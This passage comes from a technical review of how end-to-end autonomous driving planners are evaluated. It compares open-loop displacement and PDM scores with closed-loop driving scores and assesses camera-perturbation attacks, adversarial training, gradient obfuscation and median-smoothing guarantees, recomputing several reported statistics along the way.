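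*Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* found a reason for such results on nuScenes. A simple network that received the car's own speed and acceleration, but no information about the road or the traffic, matched the best planners on open-loop measures. About 75% of nuScenes is simple straight driving, according to *iPad* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025), so continuing at the current speed is usually close to what the human driver did.

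Displacement error can expose such a planner on harder data. When Guo and colleagues compared planners on Bench2Drive, AD-MLP, which also ignores the sensors, had by far the largest error (3.64 m). It completed no route without a violation, and its Driving Score was 18.

Wang and colleagues compared L2 error with the Driving Score for seven planners. In the table, rank 1 is the lowest value in each column.

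| Planner | L2 error | Rank | Driving Score | Rank | Squared difference of ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 0.73 m | 1 | 37.7 | 2 | 1 |
| Hydra-MDP | 0.82 m | 2 | 52.8 | 6 | 16 |
| VAD | 0.91 m | 3 | 39.4 | 3 | 0 |
| Hydra-NeXt | 0.92 m | 4 | 65.9 | 7 | 9 |
| ThinkTwice | 0.95 m | 5 | 39.9 | 4 | 1 |
| DriveAdapter | 1.01 m | 6 | 42.9 | 5 | 1 |
| TCP | 1.70 m | 7 | 23.6 | 1 | 36 |

UniAD has the lowest error but the second-lowest Driving Score, while Hydra-NeXt drives best with an error 19 cm larger. The squared differences add up to 64, so Spearman's rank correlation is

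$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\times 64}{7\,(7^2-1)} \approx -0.14$$

The correlation would be −1 if lower error always went with better driving. The paper reports −0.36, which doesn't follow from its table, although its correlations for the PDM score and the subscores are correct. Both −0.36 and the value calculated from the table are compatible with no relationship. The result also depends heavily on TCP. Without TCP, the correlation is +0.37, which would mean that planners with larger errors drove better.

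Seven planners are too few to rule out a useful relationship, since a rough 95% interval for the correlation runs from −0.8 to 0.7. The larger table in Guo and colleagues lists both measures for eleven planners and variants, five of which are also in the table above. The rank correlation in that larger table is −0.26, or −0.01 without AD-MLP, so there is still no sign that displacement error helps rank working planners.

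The L2 error in this comparison also covers only two seconds, and the reference path comes from an automated expert in the simulator. L2 error over a longer horizon might predict driving performance better, as it did in the study by Sun and colleagues. But two versions of TCP have the same L2 error, 1.70 m, and Driving Scores of 40.7 and 59.9. They differ in how they turn the network's output into steering and braking, so no measure of the planned path could have predicted the difference in score.

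### The PDM score as a predictor

Wang and colleagues also collected PDM scores from NAVSIM for eight planners and found a rank correlation of 0.90 between those scores and the Driving Score. The table adds a ninth planner, iPad, from Guo and colleagues.

| Planner | PDM score | No at-fault collision (NC) | Ego progress (EP) | Driving Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 83.4 | 97.8 | 78.8 | 45.8 |
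| Hydra-MDP | 86.5 | 98.3 | 78.7 | 60.0 |
| WoTE | 88.3 | 98.5 | 81.9 | 61.7 |
| Hydra-NeXt | 88.6 | 98.1 | 81.8 | 73.9 |
| VADv2 | 89.3 | 98.3 | 82.3 | 76.2 |
| SafeDrive | 91.6 | 99.5 | 84.3 | 66.8 |
| iPad | 91.7 | 98.6 | 88.0 | 65.0 |
| SparseDriveV2 | 92.0 | 98.5 | 88.6 | 89.2 |
| DriveSuprim | 93.5 | 98.6 | 91.3 | 83.0 |

UniAD, Hydra-MDP and Hydra-NeXt appear in both comparisons. The PDM score ranks these three correctly, while L2 error ranks them in reverse. That is encouraging for the PDM score, but adding iPad lowers its correlation from 0.90 to 0.83, and the rough 95% interval for the original eight is wide, from 0.55 to 0.98.

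The Driving Scores come from several papers, and most are from single runs, although the same planner's score can vary by about five points between runs. The two-point gap between Hydra-NeXt and VADv2 is smaller than that variation. The planners also differ in their sensors and image networks. Researchers normally train one network on NAVSIM's real images and another on CARLA's rendered ones, so a planner's two scores come from the same design but different trained networks.

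The L2 and PDM comparisons can't be merged because they use different scoring rules. The L2 comparison follows the CARLA rules, which multiply the score by 0.70 for each slow-driving infraction. The PDM comparison follows Bench2Drive's own rules, which report speed separately and allow more time. Hydra-NeXt scores 65.9 under the CARLA rules and 73.9 under Bench2Drive's.

This difference undermines the paper's explanation for SafeDrive's ranking. SafeDrive has the best collision, drivable-area and time-to-collision results on NAVSIM but only the fifth-best Driving Score of the original eight planners. Wang and colleagues attribute this to penalties for slow driving, but the scoring rules used here report slow driving separately. Hydra-NeXt and VADv2 made less progress than SafeDrive on NAVSIM, but their Driving Scores are seven and nine points higher.

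Among the subscores, ego progress has the highest correlation with the Driving Score (0.83), and NC has the lowest (0.45). Wang and colleagues suggest a possible mechanism, which they call the snowball effect. Driving slightly too slowly for four seconds barely lowers the NAVSIM score, but over a whole route the car may miss a green light, wait through the red phase and run out of time.

Collisions are still worth counting in a perturbation test, despite the low correlation for NC. All the planners score between 97.8 and 99.5 on clean inputs, so there is hardly any variation to correlate. A perturbation can push NC far below that range, and differences of 20 or 30 points could predict closed-loop crashes much better.

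### Checkpoints of one planner

A perturbation test usually compares a planner with itself, so correlations across different designs are only partly relevant. Wang and colleagues cite a Waymo study in which open-loop loss and closed-loop failures followed a power law within one family of networks but not across families.

Guo and colleagues examined 20 checkpoints of iPad, copies of the network saved at different points late in training. A PDMS-like score and its progress component correlated positively with the closed-loop results. The collision, time-to-collision and comfort components correlated negatively, so checkpoints that did better on these open-loop checks tended to drive worse. They suggest that the collision checks mislead because the other cars repeat recorded movements and don't react, and that the comfort check does so because Bench2Drive has many hazards that require abrupt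 braking.

L2 error also correlated negatively with closed-loop performance. Taken literally, this means that checkpoints with lower error tended to drive better, which would support displacement error as a metric. The paper presents the result as consistent with earlier work and doesn't discuss the sign. With 20 checkpoints, a correlation weaker than about 0.44 could easily be chance, and late checkpoints of one network may differ too little to rank reliably.

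### Turns that planners plan well and drive badly

*LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) examines right-angle turns at junctions in detail. On NAVSIM, four leading planners produced successful plans for 86% to 95% of 2,406 turning scenes. A plan succeeded if it completed at least half of the driver's change of heading within four seconds and passed checks for collisions, road edges, driving direction and traffic lights.

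The researchers then let the same planners drive 269 turns in three simulators that reconstruct scenes from real recordings. The pass rule was more lenient there, as it ignored red lights, but the pass rates were far lower:

| Planner | PDM score | AlpaSim | Odyssey | HUGSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 89.5 | 19% | 13% | 42% |
| DrivoR | 93.7 | 13% | 38% | 54% |
| WA-JEPA | 91.7 | 9% | 33% | 68% |
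| garage | 88.6 | 54% | 41% | 51% |
| Recorded human drive | 94.6 | 100% | 89% | 88% |

The planner with the lowest PDM score, garage, passed the most turns in two of the three simulators. However, its developers also report results on AlpaSim and may have selected it partly for those results. Collisions with other vehicles caused only about a tenth of the failures. More often, the car left the road or hit something beside the road.

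NAVSIM misses these failures because each plan starts from a position the human driver reached. In about half of the turning scenes, the car is already turning, and nearly every plan continues the turn. When the researchers placed garage at the human driver's positions inside junctions in AlpaSim, its planned point two seconds ahead was more than 1 m from the human path in 2% to 3% of frames. When garage drove by itself, the share rose to 12% because its earlier errors made its later plans worse.

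Gao and colleagues also changed the car's position or its plan at the junction, in turns that the planner otherwise passes. They replaced the plan for half a second with one whose point two seconds ahead lay 0.6 or 1.8 m to the side, then returned control to the planner. This is the most direct evidence here on how a displaced plan affects the drive, because they set the displacement themselves. The table shows how many turns failed. "Own planner" is a lane-keeping network that they trained to turn.

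| Change | garage | Own planner | WA-JEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car shifted sideways by 5 cm | 0 of 34 | 1 of 54 | 0 of 88 |
| Car rotated 4° toward the inside of the turn | 3 of 17 | 5 of 27 | 0 of 44 |
| Car rotated 4° toward the outside | 0 of 17 | 0 of 26 | 14 of 44 |
| Plan moved 0.6 m toward the inside | 1 of 17 | 2 of 27 | 0 of 44 |
| Plan moved 1.8 m toward the inside | 6 of 16 | 11 of 27 | 0 of 44 |
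| Plan moved 1.8 m toward the outside | 1 of 17 | 3 of 27 | 9 of 44 |

The same 1.8 m displacement caused failures in 11 of 27 turns or in none of 44, depending on the planner and the direction. During the half second that the wrong plan was in force, the car moved sideways by at most 0.1 m but turned by 3° to 6°, so measuring only its sideways position in that time would have shown almost no effect. All of garage's failures came after it had regained control, and in each one its first new plan did not steer the car back.

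Small corrections could also make a failing turn succeed. The researchers rotated each plan by the car's current heading error, typically 0.7° in AlpaSim and 1.8° in Odyssey. With this correction, 36 of 71 failed turns succeeded, compared with 3 of 71 when the direction of the rotation was random. These angles move the end of a 20 m plan by 0.24 and 0.63 m, so an FDE of well under a metre can decide whether a turn at a junction succeeds.

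How well planners recover depends on the kind of error and where it occurs. In HUGSIM, some runs began with the car 0.5 m to one side, usually 25 m before the junction. At the junction entry, the researchers' own planner still had about a fifth of this offset, and AutoVLA had two thirds. Heading errors had largely disappeared 10 m before the entry, but the same planners often failed to correct new heading errors inside the junction. A value of $k$ measured on the approach would have made recovery inside the junction look far better than it was.

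After extra training on pushes at junctions, the researchers' planner handled 23 of 27 pushed turns, compared with 14 for a version trained equally long without pushes. But it didn't get better at the turns it drove by itself on any of the three benchmarks. Recovering from a tester's disturbance is therefore weak evidence that a planner can recover from its own errors.

### Perturbed cameras in closed loop

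In *AD2*, Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026) perturbed camera images while two planners, Transfuser and Interfuser, drove in CARLA. Both planners combine cameras with lidar, but the lidar and all other sensors stayed clean. Interfuser also has a safety controller that can override its plan. Both planners drove a single 1,130 m route in dense traffic, with 20 simulation steps a second.

The perturbations imitate three attacks that need no access to the planner:

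- **Blur:** sound waves disturb the camera's image stabiliser.
- **Ghost objects:** small pixel changes make an object detector report things that aren't there. The limit is 4 or 8 in the maximum norm, presumably in pixel levels.
- **Coloured stripes:** electromagnetic interference corrupts the image on its way from the camera. The study tests three severities.

Each perturbation applied to every step, every fourth step or every eleventh. On clean images, Transfuser had a Driving Score of 100 and Interfuser 74.2. The scores under perturbation were:

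| Perturbation | Transfuser, every step | Every 4th | Every 11th | Interfuser, every step | Every 4th | Every 11th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blur | 0.1 | 18.0 | 36.0 | 1.5 | 26.1 | 70.0 |
| Ghost objects, limit 4 | 23.4 | 1.1 | 60.0 | 70.0 | 70.0 | 42.0 |
| Ghost objects, limit 8 | 5.4 | 21.6 | 60.0 | 50.0 | 35.0 | 42.0 |
| Stripes, low | 13.0 | 13.0 | 60.0 | 70.0 | 100 | 60.0 |
| Stripes, medium | 69.9 | 100 | 21.6 | 100 | 42.0 | 70.0 |
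| Stripes, high | 0.3 | 100 | 21.6 | 60.0 | 12.6 | 100 |

Continuous blur cut both scores to nearly zero, and blurring fewer images did less damage. The other results are erratic. Severe stripes in every fourth image left Transfuser with a perfect score, while the same stripes in every eleventh image cut it to 21.6. Interfuser sometimes did better with perturbed images than with clean ones, because it drove so cautiously in its clean run that it ran out of time. Ghost objects did more damage at the higher limit, as the paper claims, in three of the six comparisons. They did equal damage in two and less in one.

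Chance could explain much of this. The study covers one route and reports no repeated runs. A drop from 100 to 60 reflects a single collision with a vehicle, which slightly different traffic might have prevented. The collapse under continuous blur is much harder to attribute to chance, since Transfuser had eleven collisions and ran three red lights.

Low scores can also have different causes. Under continuous severe stripes, Transfuser scored 0.3 because it covered about 3 m of the route, though it committed no infractions. When blur affected every fourth image, it finished the route but scored 18.0, or $100\times0.5\times0.6\times0.6$, which corresponds to hitting one pedestrian and two vehicles.

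In that run with three collisions, the car's average distance from the lane centre was 0.13 m, less than the 0.23 m of the clean run. Ghost objects at limit 4 in every image also led to three collisions, with an average distance of 0.20 m. Continuous blur raised the average distance to 1.47 m. Average sideways deviation can reveal that a car has lost its lane, but not that it braked too late while staying in its lane.

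Sahu and colleagues also built a detector for these perturbations. It compares the overlapping views of three cameras and two successive frames, and classifies the images as clean or as one of the three attacks. They trained it on one route and tested it on another, where it classified all 4,450 samples correctly and took 0.16 milliseconds for each. The test included 1,780 clean samples. Even if these were independent, zero false alarms would still be compatible with a rate of 0.17%, which at 20 frames a second is one false alarm every 30 seconds. The test used the same attacks as the training data, and the attacker didn't try to evade detection. Sahu and colleagues left the car's response to an alarm to future work, so the detector's effect on the Driving Score is unknown.

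### Measuring displacement and harm together

To find out whether plan shift predicts harm under attack, a study has to measure both for the same planner, perturbation and scenes. Sahu and colleagues compare their work with three earlier attack studies on complete driving systems, none of which measures both open-loop displacement and closed-loop harm. Two measure steering error, on recorded images or in a simulator without traffic. The third measures L2 error and collisions, but only on recorded data.

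Zeng and colleagues come closer by testing SimLingo in both open loop and closed loop. The attack that shifted the plan least in open loop still stopped the car on every closed-loop route. But the two tests used different scenes, so we can't tell from the results whether the scenes with the largest plan shifts are also the ones that end in a crash.

A tester with a simulator could answer this question as follows:

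1. Save the state of the simulation shortly before a junction or an obstacle.
2. Run the planner once with the clean input and once with the perturbed input, and record the plan shift.
3. Restart from the saved state and let the car drive, with and without the perturbation, several times each.
4. Compare the plan shift with the added collisions and road departures, scene by scene.

In step 3, a perturbation that a search has optimised for a particular image no longer fits after the car has moved, so the tester has to run the search again in every cycle or use a single perturbation that works on many images. The tester also needs about 200 independent runs of each kind to distinguish a failure rate of 20% from one of 10%, many more than the single route in *AD2* or the ten routes in the test by Zeng and colleagues.

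### What a simulator cannot settle

A closed-loop result depends on the simulator's controller, images and traffic as well as the planner. Gao and colleagues tested their own planner in Odyssey with two different controllers. Odyssey's controller carried out about 8% of a planned correction every half second, while one modelled on AlpaSim's carried out 22%. If these were values of $k$, a steady error of 0.1 m per cycle would build up and level off at 1.2 m with Odyssey's controller and 0.45 m with the other. But the faster controller made the car cut corners, and it drove cleanly through only 6 of the 12 turns it had managed with Odyssey's controller.

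Simulators also contain mistakes. Gao and colleagues found that HUGSIM's controller followed a wrong reference heading, and that a time limit made results depend on how busy the computer was. Testers can catch timing faults like this by repeating a run with the same settings, which should give the same result. Errors such as the wrong heading are harder to notice because they affect every planner.

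Rendered images are a particular concern when the perturbation is in the pixels, because the search for a perturbation may rely on details that real cameras don't produce. Testers can partly check for this by running the planner on real and rendered images from the same position. For garage, the number of wrong plans in junctions was almost identical, 4 and 5 out of 182. This comparison is possible only where the recording car drove, and a perturbed car soon leaves that path.

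Simulated traffic can make a planner look worse or better than it is. In AlpaSim, the other vehicles repeat their recorded movements, so they often hit cautious cars from behind. CARLA's vehicles do react, but they follow a set of rules. Guo and colleagues note that simulations often model unexpected human behaviour and unusual conditions poorly.

A simulator can estimate how often a perturbation leads to a crash, but not how often the perturbation occurs. *AD2* produced its blur with image-processing software. Experiments on real cameras would be needed to show whether someone with a loudspeaker could blur a moving car's camera 20 times a second for the length of a route.

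## Comparing planners and testing defences

Many perturbation tests are used to find out which of two planners handles the same disturbance better, or whether a defence has improved a planner. They aren't meant to estimate how often a car would crash. Testing a defence also means comparing two planners, the defended and undefended versions, so the same rules apply to both kinds of test.

### The same scenes, budget and search

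Both planners should be tested on the same scenes with the same perturbation budget, and the attacker should have the same access to each. If one planner also uses lidar and the attacker can alter only camera images, the result partly measures the benefit of the extra sensor. In the Audi test, Mohan and colleagues kept the inputs, planning horizon and protocol the same for all three planners, but not the traffic.

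Equal search effort means equal computing time, and the search settings can differ between planners. *Off the Rails* used the same number of search steps for every planner, but GTRS-Dense may have looked robust because the search followed the wrong scores. Testers should adapt the search to each planner's design and try the same set of attack objectives on every planner.

Evaluators should subtract one planner's error from the other's in each scene, because errors usually vary far more between scenes than between planners. Suppose each planner's error has a standard deviation of 2 m across scenes, and the difference between the two planners' errors in the same scene has a standard deviation of 0.3 m. With 100 scenes per planner, the standard error of the mean difference is 0.28 m if the planners face different scenes and 0.03 m if they face the same ones.

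Even the 0.03 m is too optimistic if many scenes come from the same drive. For example, a test might use 100 scenes, ten from each of ten driving logs. In six logs planner B is 0.4 m worse than planner A in every scene, and in the other four it is 0.2 m better, so on average B is 0.16 m worse. A bootstrap estimates the uncertainty by repeatedly drawing a new sample from the data, with replacement, and recalculating the average. Drawing single scenes gives a 95% interval of 0.10 to 0.22 m, which suggests that B is worse. Drawing whole logs gives −0.02 to 0.34 m, which includes zero, so B may not be worse. The second interval is the right one because the test contains only ten independent drives.

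*When the Score Becomes the Target* (2026) calculates both intervals for changes in driving scores. For several changes, including one in GTRS-Dense's jerkiness, the interval contains zero when the bootstrap draws whole logs. In closed-loop tests, the plans within one drive also depend on each other, so *ExecDiffuser* (2026) resamples whole scenarios rather than single plans.

*ContinualDrive* (2026) adds a sign-flip test. If two planners were equally good, each scenario's difference could just as well have had the opposite sign, so the test flips the signs at random 100,000 times and counts how often the average is as large as the observed average. The study also calculates the smallest difference it could reliably detect, because "no significant difference" may only mean that the test used too few scenarios.

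Collision counts are especially weak evidence. In the MOVER experiments, Li and colleagues counted 29 collisions for one planner and 18 for another among 15,357 checks. The second count is 38% lower, but a gap this large would arise by chance 14% of the time even if every check were independent. They also warn against interpreting differences of a few millimetres between planners trained only once each. A defence usually requires new training, so testers should repeat that training several times and report how much the results vary.

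### Why ratios give the wrong ranking

Suppose a perturbation raises one planner's error from 0.05 to 0.50 m and another's from 0.70 to 1.40 m. The first planner's error grows tenfold and the second's doubles, but the second's increases by more (0.70 m against 0.45 m) and ends up almost three times as large.

*FocalAD* (2025) uses such a ratio as evidence of robustness. Its planner's collision rate rose from 0.09% on nuScenes to 0.97% on a version with more aggressive traffic, an "increase factor" of 10.8 and the smallest of the planners compared. Its 0.97% rate was also the lowest, so the conclusion holds, but the factor adds little support. A planner whose rate rose from 0.5% to 2% would have a factor of only 4, yet it would collide about twice as often as FocalAD's in the aggressive traffic. The factor also depends on very few collisions. In a test with as many checks as the one by Li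 and colleagues, a rate of 0.09% is about 14 collisions, and four more on the original nuScenes would lower the factor from about 11 to about 8.

The added error can mislead as well. Schumann, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction*, tested a defence that makes 20 noisy copies of a vehicle's past path and averages the forecasts for them. These are the results for ADAPT, a trajectory predictor, at German roundabouts with a perturbation limit of 1 m:

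| Version of ADAPT | Clean ADE | Perturbed ADE | Added error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0.54 m | 0.75 m | 0.21 m | 1.39 |
| Light noise on acceleration and steering | 0.49 m | 0.57 m | 0.08 m | 1.15 |
| Heavy noise on positions | 3.54 m | 3.57 m | 0.02 m | 1.01 |

The last version has the smallest added error and the smallest ratio, but only because its forecasts are so poor that the attack can hardly make them worse. The second version is better than the undefended one in every column. Listing clean and perturbed errors side by side makes it obvious which defence is useful, because ratios alone would rank the useless one first.

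### Adversarial training

Each step of adversarial training first searches for a perturbation that raises the loss, then adjusts the network to lower the loss on the perturbed input. *Module-wise Adaptive Adversarial Training for End-to-end Autonomous Driving*, from 2024, describes itself as the first study of this defence for end-to-end driving. Its method, MA²T, further trains a planner that has already been trained. This takes three passes through the data for UniAD, at a day per pass, and ten passes for VAD.

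MA²T perturbs the input of each component, not just the camera images. It optimises each perturbation to raise the combined loss of all components, and adjusts each component's weight in that loss every 100 batches. In the study's comparison, this combined loss worked better than optimising each perturbation against its own component's loss or against the planning loss alone.

The results below are average L2 errors in metres over three seconds on nuScenes. "Ordinary" means adversarial training on images perturbed with FGSM, and AutoAttack is a standard set of attacks.

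| Attack | UniAD, undefended | UniAD, ordinary | UniAD, MA²T | VAD, undefended | VAD, ordinary | VAD, MA²T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.08 | 1.43 | 1.28 | 0.73 | 1.14 | 1.08 |
| FGSM | 2.18 | 1.41 | 1.62 | 0.96 | 1.30 | 0.94 |
| PGD, maximum norm | 2.43 | 1.99 | 1.72 | 0.93 | 1.20 | 0.89 |
| AutoAttack | 2.55 | 2.15 | 1.78 | 1.35 | 1.42 | 1.24 |

As noted earlier, the UniAD and VAD columns probably follow different averaging protocols, so they are not comparable with each other.

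MA²T clearly helped UniAD, lowering the error under AutoAttack by 0.77 m while raising the clean error by 0.20 m. It helped VAD much less. The gain was 0.02 m under FGSM and at most 0.11 m under any direct attack on the images, although the paper's text gives 0.58 m. Ordinary training left VAD with a higher error under FGSM, at 1.30 m, but most of that error was present without any attack.

A constant 2 cm would not matter on the road, since even the narrow-lane example allowed 25 cm of sideways error. But under VAD's protocol, an average of 2 cm could come from 36 cm at the last waypoint of every plan, or from errors of 2 m in one scene out of a hundred. Only the results for individual scenes could show whether the defence prevented a few serious failures. The 2 cm could also be due to chance, since the paper averages MA²T's results over five training runs but doesn't give the spread between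 them in this table.

The defence also seems to have a serious drawback for VAD, since it raises the error on clean inputs by 35 cm. If it reduces the error on attacked inputs by 11 cm, as it does under AutoAttack, it would lower the average error only if more than three quarters of all inputs were attacked. For UniAD, the threshold is about a fifth.

The clean error of 1.08 m for the defended VAD may be a misprint, however. FGSM and PGD both appear to lower the defended planner's error, and images perturbed to mislead the undefended VAD or UniAD lower it further, to 0.73 and 0.72 m. It would be odd for attacks to reduce a planner's error by a third. The undefended UniAD also has a clean error of 1.08 m, so the number may have been copied into the wrong part of the table. If the true value is about 0.7 m, the defence adds almost nothing to VAD's clean error, but it still reduces the error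 under FGSM by only 2 cm.

The closed-loop test in CARLA has a similar problem. It applied one fixed perturbation to all images. UniAD's Driving Score fell from 39.4 to 37.9 without the MA²T defence and to 38.9 with it, differences well within the usual variation between runs. VAD's score fell from 37.7 to 25.6 without the defence. With it, the score was 35.4 in the paper's table but 26.9 in its text, so MA²T recovered either most of the loss or very little.

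### What newer defences add

*Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026) also trains planners on cases that defeat them, but it changes the traffic instead of the sensor data. Its search designs dangerous manoeuvres by other road users that exploit the weaknesses of a particular planner. The study measured collision rates in NeuroNCAP, a closed-loop test of dangerous encounters:

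| Additional training scenes | SparseDrive | DiffusionDrive |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.0% | 37.5% |
| Dangerous scenes written as scripts | 17.9% | 34.3% |
| Adversarial scenes aimed at no particular planner | 19.1% | 38.8% |
| Adversarial scenes aimed at this planner | 12.2% | 19.2% |

This is stronger evidence than the VAD results for MA²T, because the outcome is collisions in closed loop and the error on clean nuScenes data rose by at most 6 cm. The two middle rows are controls showing that more dangerous scenes alone would not have helped DiffusionDrive much. However, the planners trained on scenes similar to those in the test, and the collision rates don't show whether the planners also resist altered camera images.

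Other recent defences work on the input. To counter the corrupted instructions in *ReasonBreak*, Teymoorianfard and colleagues clean up the text before it reaches the planner, which substantially reduced the success of their attacks. They acknowledge that this does not address an attacker who adapts to the clean-up. The image detector of Sahu and colleagues does not address adaptive attackers either.

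### Defences that only hide the gradient

A defence can make the search fail without making the planner any safer. For example, a planner might round the car's measured speed to the nearest 0.5 m/s. Tiny changes in the speed don't change the rounded value, so the gradient is zero, PGD doesn't change the input, and the test measures no displacement. But the planner rounds 10.2 m/s to 10.0 and 10.3 m/s to 10.5, so an error of 0.1 m/s can move the end of a four-second plan by 2 m.

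Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, found this problem in seven of nine defences for image classifiers that a leading conference had accepted that year. Their new attacks broke six of the seven completely and the seventh partly. The other two defences used adversarial training, which did not obstruct the gradient. They traced the problem to rounding and similar steps, to random changes to the input, which make each gradient unreliable, and to long chains of calculation, which can make gradients vanish or explode.

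The most direct way to test a defence is with an attack designed to get around it. In the rounding example, the search can calculate the gradient as if the planner didn't round, but measure the displacement with the real planner. If the defence adds random noise, the search can average the gradient over many samples of the noise.

The MA²T study includes three attacks of this kind, which perturb the planner's components directly, as the training did. Against the strongest one, the defence lowered UniAD's error by 3.49 m, or 58%, which implies a fall from about 6.0 to 2.5 m. The remaining error was still well above the 1.78 m measured under AutoAttack. An attacker would need access to the network's internals to do this, so the 2.5 m figure is more useful as a test of the defence than as an estimate of risk.

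Besides the gradient-free search described earlier, testers can try perturbations made for another planner. These shouldn't do more damage than a direct attack either, and if they do, the defence may be hiding the gradient. In the defended VAD, images made to mislead an adversarially trained VAD caused an error of 1.23 m, more than five of the six direct attacks did. This is probably because five search steps were too few, since the undefended VAD shows much the same pattern. Its error was 1.21 m with the transferred images and smaller with four of the direct attacks. Running every check on the undefended planner as well helps to distinguish a weak search from a defence that hides the gradient.

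Tests of transferred attacks also need a random-noise control. In one test in *Systematic Discovery of Semantic Attacks in Online Map Construction through Conditional Diffusion* (2026), three kinds of image made to mislead a map-building network each moved VAD's plan by 0.44 to 0.45 m. VAD, like SimLingo, may react that much to almost any alteration.

The error should also rise with perturbation strength. Schumann, Figueiredo and colleagues found that light smoothing flattened ADAPT's curve for left turns, with errors of 1.51, 1.56 and 1.43 m at limits of 0.25, 0.5 and 1 m. They interpret the flat curve as a sign that attack size matters less. But in any worst-case sweep, a fall like the one at 1 m means that the search missed worse perturbations. It may have missed them because the smoothing is random and the paper describes no averaging of gradients over the noisy copies. The undefended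 error at 1 m was 2.95 m, so smoothing probably helps, though by less than the measured difference.

For camera images, a simple version of this check sets the perturbation limit to half the pixel range, which lets an attacker turn any image uniform grey. If the search finds less displacement than a grey image causes, the search has failed.

Passing these checks doesn't prove that the gradient is sound. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) object that researchers had begun to treat the warning signs as a complete test, although the signs don't cover every case. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025) calls for more research on attackers who can't see inside the network, since most driving systems are closed to outsiders. That is sensible for estimating risk, but a test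 of a defence should still give the attacker full access, because a defence that depends on secrecy fails once the design leaks.

### Bounds from median smoothing

Some defences have a proven guarantee, which doesn't depend on the strength of a search for harmful perturbations. *Detection as Regression* (Chiang, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) introduced median smoothing for object detectors, and the method works for any network that outputs numbers. For a planner, it adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to many copies of the input, runs the planner on each copy and takes the median of each output coordinate.

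Let $q_p(x)$ be the value below which a share $p$ of the noisy outputs lie for one coordinate, and $m(x)$ their median. For every perturbation $\delta$ with a Euclidean norm below $\varepsilon$,

$$q_{\Phi(-\varepsilon/\sigma)}(x) \;\le\; m(x+\delta) \;\le\; q_{\Phi(\varepsilon/\sigma)}(x)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If $\varepsilon=\sigma$, then $\Phi(-1)\approx0.16$ and $\Phi(1)\approx0.84$, so the median stays between the 16th and 84th percentiles of the noisy outputs for the clean input. If $\varepsilon=2\sigma$, the range widens to between the 2nd and 98th percentiles.

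The bound holds because a perturbation only shifts the distribution of noisy inputs, and the shifted distribution still overlaps the original. Suppose 84% of the noisy plans end less than 0.5 m to the left of the lane centre. A shift of length $\sigma$ can reduce that share to 50% at worst, so the median endpoint is still less than 0.5 m to the left.

In practice, the tester estimates the percentiles from a sample and has to allow for sampling error. With 100 noisy copies, the 91st smallest value is a safe estimate of the 84th percentile at 95% confidence, and using it makes the bound somewhat wider.

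The limit $\varepsilon$ applies to the whole input, whereas $\sigma$ is the noise on each number, so the method is weak for camera images. With noise of a quarter of the pixel range, the case $\varepsilon=\sigma$ covers changes with a norm of up to 0.25. Changing every value in a nuScenes image by 8/255 gives a norm of about 65, as calculated earlier, which is more than 250 times as large. The method suits short lists of positions much better.

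*Certified Human Trajectory Prediction* (Bahari, Saadatnejad and colleagues, 2024) applied it to forecasts of where pedestrians will walk. The paper used 100 noisy copies and a limit of 0.1 m over nine past positions, so each position can move by only 3.3 cm if all nine shift equally. The certified FDE in the table is the greatest distance from the true final position that the bound allows. The certified collision rate is the share of cases in which another pedestrian is anywhere inside the bound.

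| Smoothed predictor | FDE | Certified FDE | Collisions | Certified collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D-Pool | 1.23 m | 2.00 m | 9.0% | 49% |
| AutoBot | 1.17 m | 2.05 m | 9.3% | 53% |
| EqMotion | 1.14 m | 2.07 m | 10.6% | 57% |

Smoothing reduced accuracy only slightly, since EqMotion's FDE was 1.12 m without it. EqMotion has the lowest ordinary error and the highest certified error, although the certified values differ by only 7 cm. The 57% is the share of forecasts for which the proof can't rule out a collision, so the share that can actually end in one may be lower.

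The width of the bound also depends on what the attacker may change and how the method handles noise. Letting the attacker change everyone's past path, instead of one pedestrian's, widened EqMotion's bound from 0.99 to 1.21 m. Filtering the noise out of each copy before forecasting narrowed the bound from 1.20 to 0.78 m at the same accuracy.

In *TrajRS*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) set a maximum error, 2 m in most of their tests on pedestrians, and calculate the largest perturbation for which their guarantee holds. If a share $p$ of the noisy copies gives an acceptable forecast, the certified limit is $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$. Within this limit, the method guarantees only that at least half of the noisy copies still give an acceptable forecast. The 2 m maximum is also generous, since the average errors of the undefended predictors were between 0.21 and 0.29 m. Checking whether a forecast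 is acceptable requires the path the pedestrian actually took, so the method can certify test results but not forecasts made on the road.

### What a bound in metres doesn't guarantee

A bound on the plan's coordinates can't tell whether the plan is safe. Suppose an obstacle stands 20 m ahead and the noisy copies are divided equally between three safe plans:

| Plan | Distance ahead at the last waypoint | Sideways position |
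|---|---|---|
| Pass on the left | 20 m | 1.5 m left |
| Pass on the right | 20 m | 1.5 m right |
| Stop in time | 8 m | 0 m |
| Median of each coordinate | 20 m | 0 m |

The smoothed plan ends inside the obstacle, although none of the three original plans does. Averaging has a similar problem. In *Clustered Randomized Smoothing for Stochastic Prediction Functions*, Figueiredo, Mathiesen and colleagues (2026) give the example of a car that may turn left at once or wait, where the average forecast matches neither action. Their method groups similar outputs, then smooths and bounds each group separately. In a test with a simulated quadrotor drone flying around obstacles, the method cut collisions by 90% compared with the best earlier smoothing method. A planner would still have to choose one of the groups, and a perturbation might change that choice.

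When the noisy plans all describe the same manoeuvre, the tester can compare the bound with the displacement-error budget for the scene. If the sideways bound for a waypoint runs from 0.2 m right to 0.5 m left and the budget is 0.6 m on each side, no perturbation within the limit can push that waypoint over the budget. The guarantee doesn't cover a pedestrian missing from the object list or a patch that exceeds the limit, and it applies to one plan, not to the drive that follows.

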